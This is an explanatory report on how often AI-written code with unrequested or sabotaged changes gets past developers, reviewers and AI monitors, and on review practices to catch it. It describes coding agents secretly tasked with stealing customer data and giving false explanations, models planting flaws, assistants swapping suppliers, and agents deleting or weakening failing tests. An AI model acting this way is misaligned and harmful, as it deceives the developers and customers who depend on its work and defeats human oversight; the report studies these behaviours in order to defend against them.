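ASMR-Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, tests how well reviewers can detect tampering in AI research. It uses nine machine learning codebases. Each has an honest version, which confirms a main result of the original paper, and one or two sabotaged versions, in which that result comes out differently.

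Auditors received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that the code was sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed five fixes, starting with the most likely.

The benchmark measures detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The score is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

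| Auditor | AUROC | First fix correct | Correct fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with experiments | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with help from language models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

Gemini, the best of the three models tested, would still rank the two projects the wrong way round about 23% of the time, ignoring ties, when given one sabotaged project and one honest one. The human participants had only two hours per project and started with an audit by GPT-5.2, so their results don't show how well an unaided expert would do.

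AUROC measures only whether sabotaged projects get higher suspicion ratings than honest ones. An auditor who rated every honest project at 80% and every sabotaged one at 90% would have a perfect score, despite rating every honest project as probably sabotaged. Real research code contains innocent bugs and odd decisions that can look like sabotage. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors mostly gave ratings above 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 mostly gave ratings below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix.

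The researchers also had models plant the flaws. Those planted by Claude Opus 4.6 were about as hard to detect as those planted by humans (the best AUROC was 0.80) but easier to repair. The best auditor's first fix was correct 68% of the time.

The benchmark may make sabotage look easier than it would be in practice. Its creators could test a flaw and try another if the finding didn't change. Most of their first attempts failed, because small changes often make little difference to modern machine learning experiments. A closely monitored model would have to predict which change would work without those trial runs. On the other hand, the auditors knew to look for sabotage, while a colleague reviewing ordinary research code usually isn't looking for it. The benchmark has only nine codebases, so the percentages could change considerably in a larger test.

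The difference between plain bugs and design choices is more useful for judging objectives. For errors in code or mathematics, Gemini's five suggested fixes nearly always included the right one. Unsuitable settings, prompts or data were harder to identify. In four of these cases, every auditor included the right fix among its five less than 20% of the time. A few of the planted design choices were reasonable in themselves but made the experiment produce the wrong result.

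The 0.6 weight on speed in the chatbot's reward is also a design choice, so auditors would probably miss it more often than a plain bug.

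## How much assistant-written code is accepted, and do developers notice a problem?

Developers at work rarely have reason to suspect sabotage, unlike the auditors in ASMR-Bench, and they decide what to do with assistant-written code many times a day. If an agent gives profit too much weight in a shop's product ranking, the change reaches customers only when the shop's developers accept it.

Statistics on how much of this code gets through are easy to misread, because they measure four different things.

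| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions that developers take, out of all those shown | Whether they read them first |
| Retention rate | Accepted code that is still there later | Whether anyone had a reason to remove it |
| Merge rate | Proposed changes that become part of a project | Whether anyone checked them |
| Review rate | Changes that a person examined | How closely the person looked |

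Merge and review rates usually concern pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone proposes for a project. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the project's code.

The review rate is the most useful of these measures for judging whether someone could have caught a changed objective. The acceptance rate is less useful because it could be high among developers who read everything and liked it, and low among developers who dismiss most suggestions for interrupting their typing.

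### Suggestions that developers accept

Early acceptance rates for Copilot were fairly low. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong et al., 2026) cites another in which only 28.7% of its suggestions were directly usable. The first study measured what developers did and the second measured how good the code was, so the suggestions developers accepted may not have been the usable ones.

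Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 suggestions that a large technology company's in-house coding tool made to 113 developers across 12 projects over six months. Developers rejected most of them, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 10% of those in the newest fifth of the logs. This doesn't show that acceptance has fallen since Copilot's early days, because the tool and the company are different. The paper appeared in January 2026, but some of the developer feedback behind it dates from spring 2024, so the logs may be old too.

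The researchers also trained a small model to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time, although it had no information about whether the code was correct. The most useful inputs were the version of the coding software and the share of suggestions the developer had accepted over the previous week. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the code before it made little difference. People may accept suggestions largely out of habit, but the tool may also have worked better on some developers' projects, giving them good reason to keep accepting.

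Acceptance rates matter less now that agents write directly into a project's files. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, run between May and July 2026 by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. On average, the developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their work code in the previous month, and that they had written about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% entirely by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because developers chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. About 22% of developers said agents wrote over 80% of their code.

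These are developers' estimates, from memory, of how much of their code agents wrote. They don't show how much of that code the developers read.

### Changes that projects keep and merge

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial measure of how much assistant-written code is kept. It compares 567 pull requests from early 2025 that were labelled as generated by Claude Code with 567 human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the human ones were accepted exactly as first submitted.

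When people revised the agent's work, they most often fixed bugs, but they also updated documentation and tidied the code. These figures cover only changes made before merging, so they don't show how much of the code remained months later. A change to the software's goals would probably last, because developers have no obvious reason to revisit code that runs and passes its tests.

Later studies found lower merge rates. Pinna and colleagues compared five agents, and *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. Qi and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests of all kinds in five projects, where nearly all the agent pull requests came from Devin, Cognition's coding agent.

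| Agent pull requests | Merged | Human pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| 567 by Claude Code (Watanabe and colleagues) | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| 7,156 by five agents (Pinna and colleagues) | 69.3% | Not compared |
| 1,105 performance fixes by six agents (Qi and colleagues) | 57% | Not compared |
| 1,059 in five projects, mostly by Devin (Qi and colleagues) | 41% | 80% |

Most of the difference between these figures probably comes from what each study counted, so they don't mean that agents got worse. Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests that someone other than the submitter had reviewed or commented on, which excludes changes that developers merged themselves without discussion. In the same data, projects merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. The rates also varied by agent, from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for Codex.

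The gap between 41% and 80% in the five projects is weaker evidence than it looks that maintainers, the people who run a project, distrust agents. Human authors often merged their own pull requests without anyone's approval, while Devin's had to wait for someone else. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans. Agents got approval less often than humans, in 35% of cases against 53%, but projects merged about 95% of approved pull requests whoever wrote them.

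Among the performance fixes, a project's past merge rate predicted the outcome better than what the fix did. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests merged 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. As with the suggestions in Jiang and colleagues' study, this could be habit. Some evidence suggests that maintainers also respond to the code. Qi and colleagues showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same project. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was simpler. However, the model's training data could have included some of these public decisions.

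### Who reviews the changes

Most agent pull requests show no sign that a person looked at them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from fairly popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other agents, which leaves 16% with any visible human involvement.

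The remaining 84% can include code that somebody checked. A maintainer can read a whole change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed because they leave no trace. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code before submitting it. The 33,596 pull requests also include some that were never merged, where a missing review does no harm.

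Pull requests from humans also often lack a recorded review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, 69.9% of the agents' and 69.2% of the humans' had no visible review by a person. If a missing record means missing oversight, much of the problem is how these projects handle all code, whoever wrote it.

A recorded review also doesn't always mean that a person checked the code. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. The comments they classed as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". AI agents write some of the reviews posted from human accounts. In one of the five projects that Qi and colleagues studied, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that a crew of AI agents had made the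 review. In 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone other than the pull request's author.

Qi and colleagues found 306 performance fixes that were written by developers' own agents and merged by those same developers. The developers merged 209 of these within an hour of submitting them, nearly always without a written comment. An hour is enough to read a short change, so speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the owner of one audio project took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix that was meant to save a result and reuse it. The code never saved the result when it had decoded the audio itself, so in that case the program kept repeating the work.

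Amplifying's *Autonomy* uses a newer but much smaller sample of 268 merged pull requests, mostly from July and August 2026, in projects that belong to an organisation or have at least a little popularity. A person had reviewed 45.5% of the pull requests. This is nearly three times Duma and colleagues' 16%, but it doesn't show that review has become more common, because Amplifying counted only merged changes and drew on a different set of projects. The rate ranged from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 13.3% for ZCode, with Codex and Devin both at 32%. With 268 cases, chance alone could move the overall figure by about six points in either direction. Amplifying calls the index a preview and warns that its numbers may change.

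Developers do merge code that contains unrequested changes in behaviour. Qi and colleagues took 30 merged performance fixes, ran the software before and after each one, and generated extra tests for the changed lines. Fourteen of the fixes altered what the program did in a way that their descriptions didn't mention. One changed a permission check so that a failed rule in one role could block access that a parent role had granted. Another, in a program that limits how often each client can make requests, meant that a client could exceed its limit whenever more than 1,024 clients were active.

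These changes look like bugs rather than new objectives. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, so 14 in 30 isn't an estimate for all agent code. Still, projects had accepted all of them, and none of the pull requests' own tests covered the inputs where the behaviour changed.

### Developers with a poisoned assistant

Merge records can't show whether a developer noticed something and decided it was fine. For that, researchers have to plant a problem and watch.

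*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 20 professional developers had an assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. Ten had a version that wrote code on request from a description in English, and ten had one that completed what they were typing. A comparison group of ten had no assistant. Each developer had three short tasks: encrypting social security numbers, looking up records in a database and finding the internet address of a website.

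The table shows how many developers in each group handed in code with each flaw. The figures in brackets are the shares of developers whose flaw came from the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Code on request | Completion | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
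| Commands that an attacker can add to | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers who asked a tool for whole pieces of code mostly used what it wrote. The completion tool did less damage, partly because developers using it usually started with an example from the web. If they pasted that in, the tool didn't make its suggestion. Today's agents are much more like the tool that wrote code on request.

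In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an assistant left their code open to SQL injection. Nine of the ten who could request code from the assistant did too. All nine got the flaw from its poisoned suggestion, but most of them would probably have made the mistake themselves.

In interviews afterwards, developers said they had mainly checked whether the code worked. Four of the ten who requested code weren't confident they understood it, and submitted it once the output looked right. Twelve of the 30 participants worked in cybersecurity, but those who had an assistant did no better overall than other developers who had one. Several developers knew about the risks but said they had been short of time.

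One of the security specialists had already picked a safe encryption mode when an unrelated error appeared. While he was fixing the error, the completion tool suggested an unsafe mode, and he accepted. A developer in that position is focused on fixing the error. Models also replaced suppliers most often in requests such as debugging, when the user's attention is probably on something else.

Another developer stopped using the assistant for her last task because she felt that if she saw its answer first, she wouldn't consider any other. The same could easily happen with a ranking formula. If the first version a developer sees gives margin a weight of 0.3, that weight may start to seem normal.

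The experiment had no group with an ordinary, unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using any assistant. This matters because ordinary assistants of that period wrote plenty of insecure code. The groups were small, and the participants were working on exercises. They might have been more careful with code that their own company would run.

### Five hours with a hidden saboteur

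Researchers at Northeastern University ran a longer and more realistic experiment with recent agents. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), developers spent about five hours on a project with one of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers had given each agent a harmful task that the developer didn't know about. In sessions without a safety monitor, 94% of developers failed to detect the sabotage.

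Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter summary, describes an experiment in which 107 participants built an online shop with an AI coding agent. The agent's hidden task was to send customers' personal data, invented for the experiment, to an outside address. The malicious code ended up in the project in 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitor. Most participants had over three years of coding experience, and 86% reported some background in security.

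In 19 further sessions, a second model monitored the agent and warned the developer about suspicious code. This reduced the share of sessions in which the sabotage succeeded to 63%. But 9 of the 16 developers who saw a clear and correct warning (56%) accepted the malicious code anyway. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

The researchers attribute the failures to developers barely reviewing the code, agents offering plausible explanations for it, and developers trusting the agents too much. Six of the nine people who accepted the code despite a warning had hardly reviewed it. One participant said they were used to "clicking approve directly". The agent told another participant that a function that sent data out of the shop was internal telemetry, meaning routine measurements of how the software is running, and the participant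 accepted it.

Participants' trust in the agents rose slightly over the session, from 3.52 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, then fell to 2.98 when the researchers revealed the sabotage. The 11 participants who caught it had started out less trusting, averaging 3.18 against 3.56 for those who missed it. With so few people in that group, this is weak evidence that suspicion helps, but it fits Perry and colleagues' finding that people who trusted their assistant more wrote less secure code.

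The 94% figure measures what developers miss, not how often agents sabotage code. The researchers asked for the sabotage, and two of the four models refused when the request was openly malicious. The participants also had no long-term stake in the shop. A developer who would have to explain a data leak to real customers might read more carefully, though the merge times in Qi and colleagues' data suggest that many don't.

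### Would a changed weight be easier to notice than stolen data?

Neither experiment involved a changed weight, so the answer has to come from comparing the two kinds of change.

In some respects, a weight should be easier to notice than sabotage. A shop has no legitimate reason to send customers' data to a stranger, so a saboteur has to disguise code that does this. A weight of 0.3 on margin is visible in the ranking function, which may be the part of the program that the owner cares about most. Its effects are also visible, and a developer who opens the shop and finds an obscure but profitable product at the top of the page may well wonder why. If the weight comes from an inherited habit, the agent isn't trying to hide it and might mention the new formula in its summary of the work.

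Data theft, however, is easier to recognise as wrong than a weight is. An unfamiliar outside address gives a monitor something specific to look for, and the monitor flagged the sabotage in 16 of 19 sessions. A monitor that looks for malicious code would have no reason to flag a weight of 0.3, and a developer who asked about the number would probably get a sensible answer about keeping the shop profitable. Some people accepted data theft because they were given a plausible explanation, and an explanation for a weight could even be true.

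A developer who agreed with the owner on a weight of 0.1 can easily see that 0.3 is wrong. But if the developer only asked for "some weight on profit", they have nothing to compare the number with, and could read the line carefully, understand it and approve it. For that developer, a changed weight is likely to be much harder to catch than code that steals data. However, the most common failure in *Coding With "Enemy"* was not reading the code, which would hide either kind of change.

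### A rough estimate of what gets through

The studies so far give enough numbers for a rough estimate of how many unrequested changes might stay in a company's code. The best figures available are for replaced suppliers. Suppose that a coding assistant makes 1,000 edits, that it replaces the user's chosen service in 2% of them, and that each replacement has an 87% chance of going unnoticed. Both percentages come from Zhang and colleagues' study of provider bias. Then:

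1,000 × 0.02 × 0.87 = 17.4

The assistant would make 20 replacements, and about 17 would remain in the code. If the edits were independent, the number would usually fall between 9 and 26 by chance.

The sum depends on several assumptions, none of them safe:

- Every edit involves code that already uses some company's service.
- Current assistants replace services as often as the models of 2024 did.
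- People who rated a response acceptable had failed to notice the replacement in it.
- Developers accept every edit in which they notice nothing wrong.
- No test, second reviewer or later rewrite removes a replacement.

Most real edits probably don't involve an outside service, so the first assumption makes the estimate too high. The third probably does too, because some of those people may have seen the replacement and not minded. The second could be wrong in either direction. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the estimate.

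| Change to the estimate | Replacements left in the code |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Only one edit in ten involves an outside service | 2 |
| The replacement rate is 0.3%, as when models added tests or functions | 3 |
| The replacement rate is 3.9%, as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 |
| Projects merge only 69.3% of the edits | 12 |
| Developers miss half of the replacements instead of 87% | 10 |

The total depends much more on how often the assistant makes a replacement, and how many edits allow one, than on how often people notice. If nobody noticed anything, the total would rise only from 17 to 20.

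The replacements also wouldn't be independent in practice. Developers at a company who all use the same assistant would tend to get the same replacement, so the 17 might all favour one supplier. That would make the pattern more harmful, but also easier to find by counting suppliers across the whole codebase.

The same calculation for ranking weights would have to start with how often assistants change a weight without being asked, and none of the studies described so far has measured that.

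## Which review practices could catch a changed objective?

A team can make changed weights easier to catch without knowing how often assistants change them. Most teams already check new code with tests, security scanners and review by a colleague. All three could miss a change like the one to the shop's ranking, where an agent tripled the weight on margin while tidying up.

### What the usual checks compare the code with

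| Check | What it compares the code with | Why a margin weight of 0.3 can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Expected results for a few chosen inputs | The list is still complete and in order |
| Security scanner | Patterns of known flaws | No catalogue lists 0.3 as a flaw |
| Code review | The reviewer's idea of what the code should do | The reviewer may not know the agreed weight |

Review has the best chance of catching a changed objective, because a person can see a weight in the code and ask about it. When an agent edits an existing weight, the review page normally shows the old value beside the new one. But if the agent also moves the function to another file, all of it may appear as new code, with no old value to compare. According to OWASP, agents also often edit files outside the request, and reviewers focused on the request miss those edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure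 in reviewing agents' work, but gives no figures.

Reviewers also spend much of their effort on other problems. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) cites research on industrial and student reviews in which most of the defects found made code harder to understand or change but didn't affect its visible behaviour. Of the 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests that Farrag analysed, 6.5% named existing code outside the change, though the true share is probably higher because the automatic count misses many such references. If the shop keeps its agreed weights in another file, a reviewer still has to think of looking there.

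There may be no reason behind a number in the code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. They had a language model label the claims in these documents and used the labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect review. According to the theory, reviewers have to reconstruct an intention for code when no person formed one, which makes them slower, less effective and less motivated, and polished code makes this worse because they review it less carefully.

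This is a theory about what practitioners say, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as something to test. It seems especially plausible for objectives, because reviewers can't tell from the code which weight the owner wanted.

Agarwal and colleagues also found signs that review is becoming more common. In their sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. That developer knows the request best, but may also have left the weight unspecified.

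### Write the objective down

A team can give reviewers something to compare the code with by putting its weights, defaults and suppliers in one file before anyone writes the program. For the shop, it might look like this:

```yaml
ranking:
  relevance: 0.6
  rating: 0.3
  margin: 0.1
defaults:
  newsletter_ticked: false
suppliers:
  email: ExampleMail
```

The program reads its settings from this file. On GitHub, a team can name an owner for any file and block changes to it until the owner approves them. OWASP recommends named reviewers for sensitive files such as deployment scripts and agents' rules files, and the same mechanism would work here. If an agent tried to raise the margin weight, the change would need approval from an owner who knows why it is 0.1.

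Written rules also help the agent. In the case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rewrote an old system and kept the rules that the code stated as explicit checks. It dropped others that depended on configuration values, optional parameters and thresholds, where objectives tend to be. Explicit requirements nearly halved failures in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, and naming the supplier in the prompt made models much less likely to replace it. None of these studies tested an objective file with an owner, so the evidence for the full practice is indirect.

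Most of the work in keeping an objective file is getting the owner and the developer to agree on the numbers, but they also have to keep reading changes to the file. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed agents' instruction files. Instruction files resemble an objective file because no compiler or test can show that their rules are right. In 71.9% of cases, nobody gave the instruction change a substantive review, and 69% of the pull requests also changed other files. A team should therefore put any change to its objective file in a separate pull request.

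An agent can also change the objective without touching the file. If the ranking code starts to measure margin on a scale of 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1 has the effect of 0.3. The team has to test what the program does to catch that.

### Change one input and check the result

In the shop, a developer could run a counterfactual test by raising only product B's margin from 0.2 to 0.9 and comparing its score with product A's.

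| Weights | B with margin 0.2 | B with margin 0.9 | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Changed | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

B ranks below A with the agreed weights, but the changed weights put B above A and the test fails. Profit is supposed to count a little in this shop, so the test allows margin to affect the scores as long as it isn't enough to put B first.

This version of the test depends on the developer choosing suitable products. Suppose the developer had used a product like B but with a relevance of 0.4. At a margin of 0.9, it would score 0.54 with the agreed weights and 0.61 with the changed ones. It would stay below A both times, so the test would pass even though the weight had tripled.

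For a simple formula like this one, it is safer to check how far the score moves:

(0.72 − 0.65) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1

(0.76 − 0.55) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3

This recovers the weight whichever product the developer picks, and would also reveal the change of scale. A direct check is enough for defaults and suppliers, such as loading the sign-up form and confirming that the newsletter box is unticked.

Paired-input tests take little effort to write and run, but someone has to think of the right input. A test that varies only margin wouldn't reveal a bonus for one brand. Researchers have used paired inputs to find age and sex bias in generated scoring functions, so the method works when people know which attribute to vary. Those studies didn't use it to protect agreed weights in a working project.

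The agent that wrote the ranking shouldn't write these tests. According to OWASP, agents sometimes respond to a failing test by deleting it, weakening it or changing it to expect whatever the code now does. The owner of the objective file should therefore also approve changes to its tests.

### Compare models from different makers

A developer can also give the same request to models from several companies and compare their choices. Suppose three models are asked for "some weight on profit" and set it at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3. The developer now knows that the request didn't specify the weight, and can agree on a value with the owner.

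The closest test of this practice concerns reliability. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by people often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems, which ran models from several companies.

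Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

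Voting would be a poor way to choose an objective, though. If two of three models gave margin a weight of 0.3, voting would select that weight even if the owner wanted 0.1. Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because models can share a habit, as most did when they favoured younger job applicants. Comparing outputs can also miss a common cause, since failures that look different may have the same root. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a manual check for this reason.

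The comparison is therefore best at catching preferences that differ between companies, such as a model's preference for its maker's cloud service. It requires writing the component more than once and having someone read the differences, which is reasonable for one scoring function but excessive for every edit.

### Have the assistant list the choices it made

An easier way to find open choices is to require the assistant to list them. For the shop's ranking, the list might include the weight on margin, the rule for tied scores and the treatment of products with no ratings. The developer can then confirm or change each one.

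*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes Aporia, an assistant that asks the programmer about design decisions as they arise. It records the answers, and the programmer can edit the record and trace it to the code. The questions are meant to slow programmers down so that they take part in the decisions instead of skimming a finished plan.

An assistant can list only the choices it recognises as open. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* notes that an agent judges its work partly by its own premises, which can include conclusions not stated in the task. If an agent has concluded that the shop mainly wants profit, it could regard 0.3 as a plain reading of the request and leave it off the list. A model with a planted preference could also leave it off.

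Developers who ignore warnings about malicious code are unlikely to read a long list of notes about formatting, so a team could restrict the list to weights, thresholds, defaults, suppliers and tie-breaks. It could also ask for an example of what each choice changes, as in Mitsui's pairs of programs. Mitsui's results suggest that such examples are feasible, but they don't show that busy developers would use them.

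### AI reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. An agent can read a whole file, its tests and its history together, and it doesn't get tired. This helps when a team has more code than it can read. But the paper credits agents only with finding errors, security weaknesses, slow code and poor style, and a program with the wrong objective may have none of these.

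Benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers miss many problems, even well-defined ones. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests that a program could run, and found that current tools identified about 40% of the issues. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into a Python project. The best agents found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judges a reviewer by its comments could easily overrate it.

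Yang and colleagues tested how well agents review changes to instruction files, which are closer to an objective. They gave three agents 446 of the pull requests that changed these files, along with the full projects, and checked how many of the human reviewers' 1,912 concerns the agents also raised.

| Test | What the AI reviewers had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Human concerns that a test can capture | About 40% |
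| Pereira and colleagues | A known bug | About 33% for the best agents |
| Yang and colleagues | Human concerns about written instructions | 3.9% for the best agent |

Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. Yang and colleagues counted a match only if the agent raised the same concern in the same direction, so an agent got no credit for other sensible comments. Most of the human concerns were substantive, though. Where the outcome was known, the pull requests' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed.

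Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are nearly blind to whether a rule should exist. Their counts support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because the agents did badly at almost everything in the test. Two of the agents caught 5 of the 98 concerns about unwarranted rules, about the same rate as for factual mistakes.

Adding more reviewers helped only a little. The three agents together found 6.9% of the concerns. In several cases, an agent loaded the instruction file as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to review. The same could happen in the shop if a rules file included an instruction for every agent to maximise profit, since the AI reviewer would read that file too.

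People who use an AI reviewer may not catch what it misses. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones. Pereira and colleagues recommend that agents assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge.

A narrower task might suit AI reviewers better. A team could give one the objective file and have it report every edit that affects a listed weight, default or supplier. The reviewer would then compare code with a written agreement instead of guessing what the owner wants. This idea is worth testing before relying on it, because unsuitable settings were harder to find than plain bugs in studies like ASMR-Bench. Newer models may do better than those in these studies.

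### Audit the finished product

Code reviewers can miss a setting that the company stores outside the code they review, as Twitter did with its ranking weights. An auditor who uses the finished online shop sees the combined effect of all its code and settings. The auditor can search for products, sign up, try to cancel, and note what the shop puts first or makes difficult.

Language-model agents can do some of this work. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had a GPT-5 agent examine 456 websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law entitles people to see the data these companies hold about them. The agent went through each site's process for requesting this data, stopping before the final submission, and looked for eight kinds of deceptive design.

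The researchers had labelled 100 of the sites by hand. On the sites where the agent completed the process, it judged correctly in 86.7% of cases whether a given design was present. It found 74.4% of the deceptive designs, and 88% of its reports were correct.

The agent found every design in which a distracting element competed with the one the user needed, and 90.9% of unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of cases of hidden information. An auditor may have to visit several pages to realise that something is missing, whereas an oversized button is visible at once.

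The accuracy figures exclude sites where the agent got stuck. The agent completed 87% of the labelled sites and 79% of the rest, and crashes and anti-bot barriers caused about half of the failures. If the designs were equally common on the sites it couldn't finish, it would have found about 65% of the designs across all the labelled sites (0.87 × 0.744). Performance on new sites could be lower, because Sun and colleagues drew some of the prompt's examples from the same 100 sites.

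A shop that audits itself has an easier job because it can switch off the barriers for its own auditor and supply a list of its intended defaults. Even so, an agent would be most useful for a first pass, with a person checking what it reports and looking for what it missed. An audit also can't establish why a design is there, such as whether the assistant added a countdown timer unasked or the owner requested it.

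A single visit to a website is a weak test of how it ranks products, because an auditor might see B above A and have no way of knowing that A should come first. Repeated searches with controlled products would help, but they amount to running counterfactual tests through the website.

### Measure what happens after release

Some changes become obvious once customers use the program. If the newsletter box starts out ticked and sign-ups jump, even a small shop will notice within days. A new email supplier should appear on a bill.

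Ranking changes are harder to see. The shop could show the old ranking to half its visitors and the new one to the other half. Suppose 3% of visitors buy something with the old ranking and 2.8% do with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of visitors needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.028 × 0.972) / (0.03 − 0.028)² ≈ 110,000

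Few small shops have that many visitors. The result could also mislead a large shop. If the average profit on a sale rises from $10 to $12, profit per visitor rises from 30 cents to about 34 cents even though fewer people buy. A company that judges experiments by profit would call the unrequested change a success. The team needs to choose its measures before release and include some that the owner doesn't want to get worse, such as returns, complaints and the relevance of the first result.

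The shop can also run an easier check that doesn't expose customers to the change. It can run last month's searches through both versions, count how often the first product differs, and check whether the new first products have higher margins. If the change was only a tidy-up, the first product should never differ. This check would catch the tripled weight, but only a release can show how customers would respond. The argument for using either method against unrequested changes rests on this reasoning, not on a trial with coding assistants.

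### Who produces the evidence?

All these practices take people's time. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Reviewers who said they would | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Usually approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
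| Block a change if they couldn't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Rahman and colleagues propose that tools attach a trail of evidence to each important change, showing what the change is claimed to do, how someone checked that claim and who answers for it. This would suit the shop's tidy-up well, because the agent's claim that it hadn't changed the ranking would need a test, and the comparison of last month's searches would refute it. The researchers haven't tested this proposal.

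The survey also suggests that more careful review may not protect objectives. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up the ranking, while understanding the purpose from the description fell from an average rank of 2.98 to 4.01. Respondents may be checking more closely that the code works and less closely what it is for. These rankings are also self-reported, and the quick merges in the previous section suggest that many people review less than they say.

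*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses other answers from the same survey to examine who bears the burden. 77.8% of respondents reported an increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. When a submitter doesn't explain a change, check it or take responsibility for it, the reviewer has to do the missing work, which the researchers call "reviewability debt".

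Respondents were especially wary of AI changes described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept such a change from a human without asking for more explanation, compared with 19.7% for one from an AI. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship.

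It seems fair for the person who ran the agent to supply the evidence, since they saved time by using it. But if they have the agent write a long justification, most of the work returns to the reviewer, who has to read it and decide whether to believe it. Evidence that the reviewer can reproduce is better. For example, a reviewer can compare a page of search results from each version of the shop in a minute, without relying on anyone's explanation.

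### What a small team and a high-stakes system need

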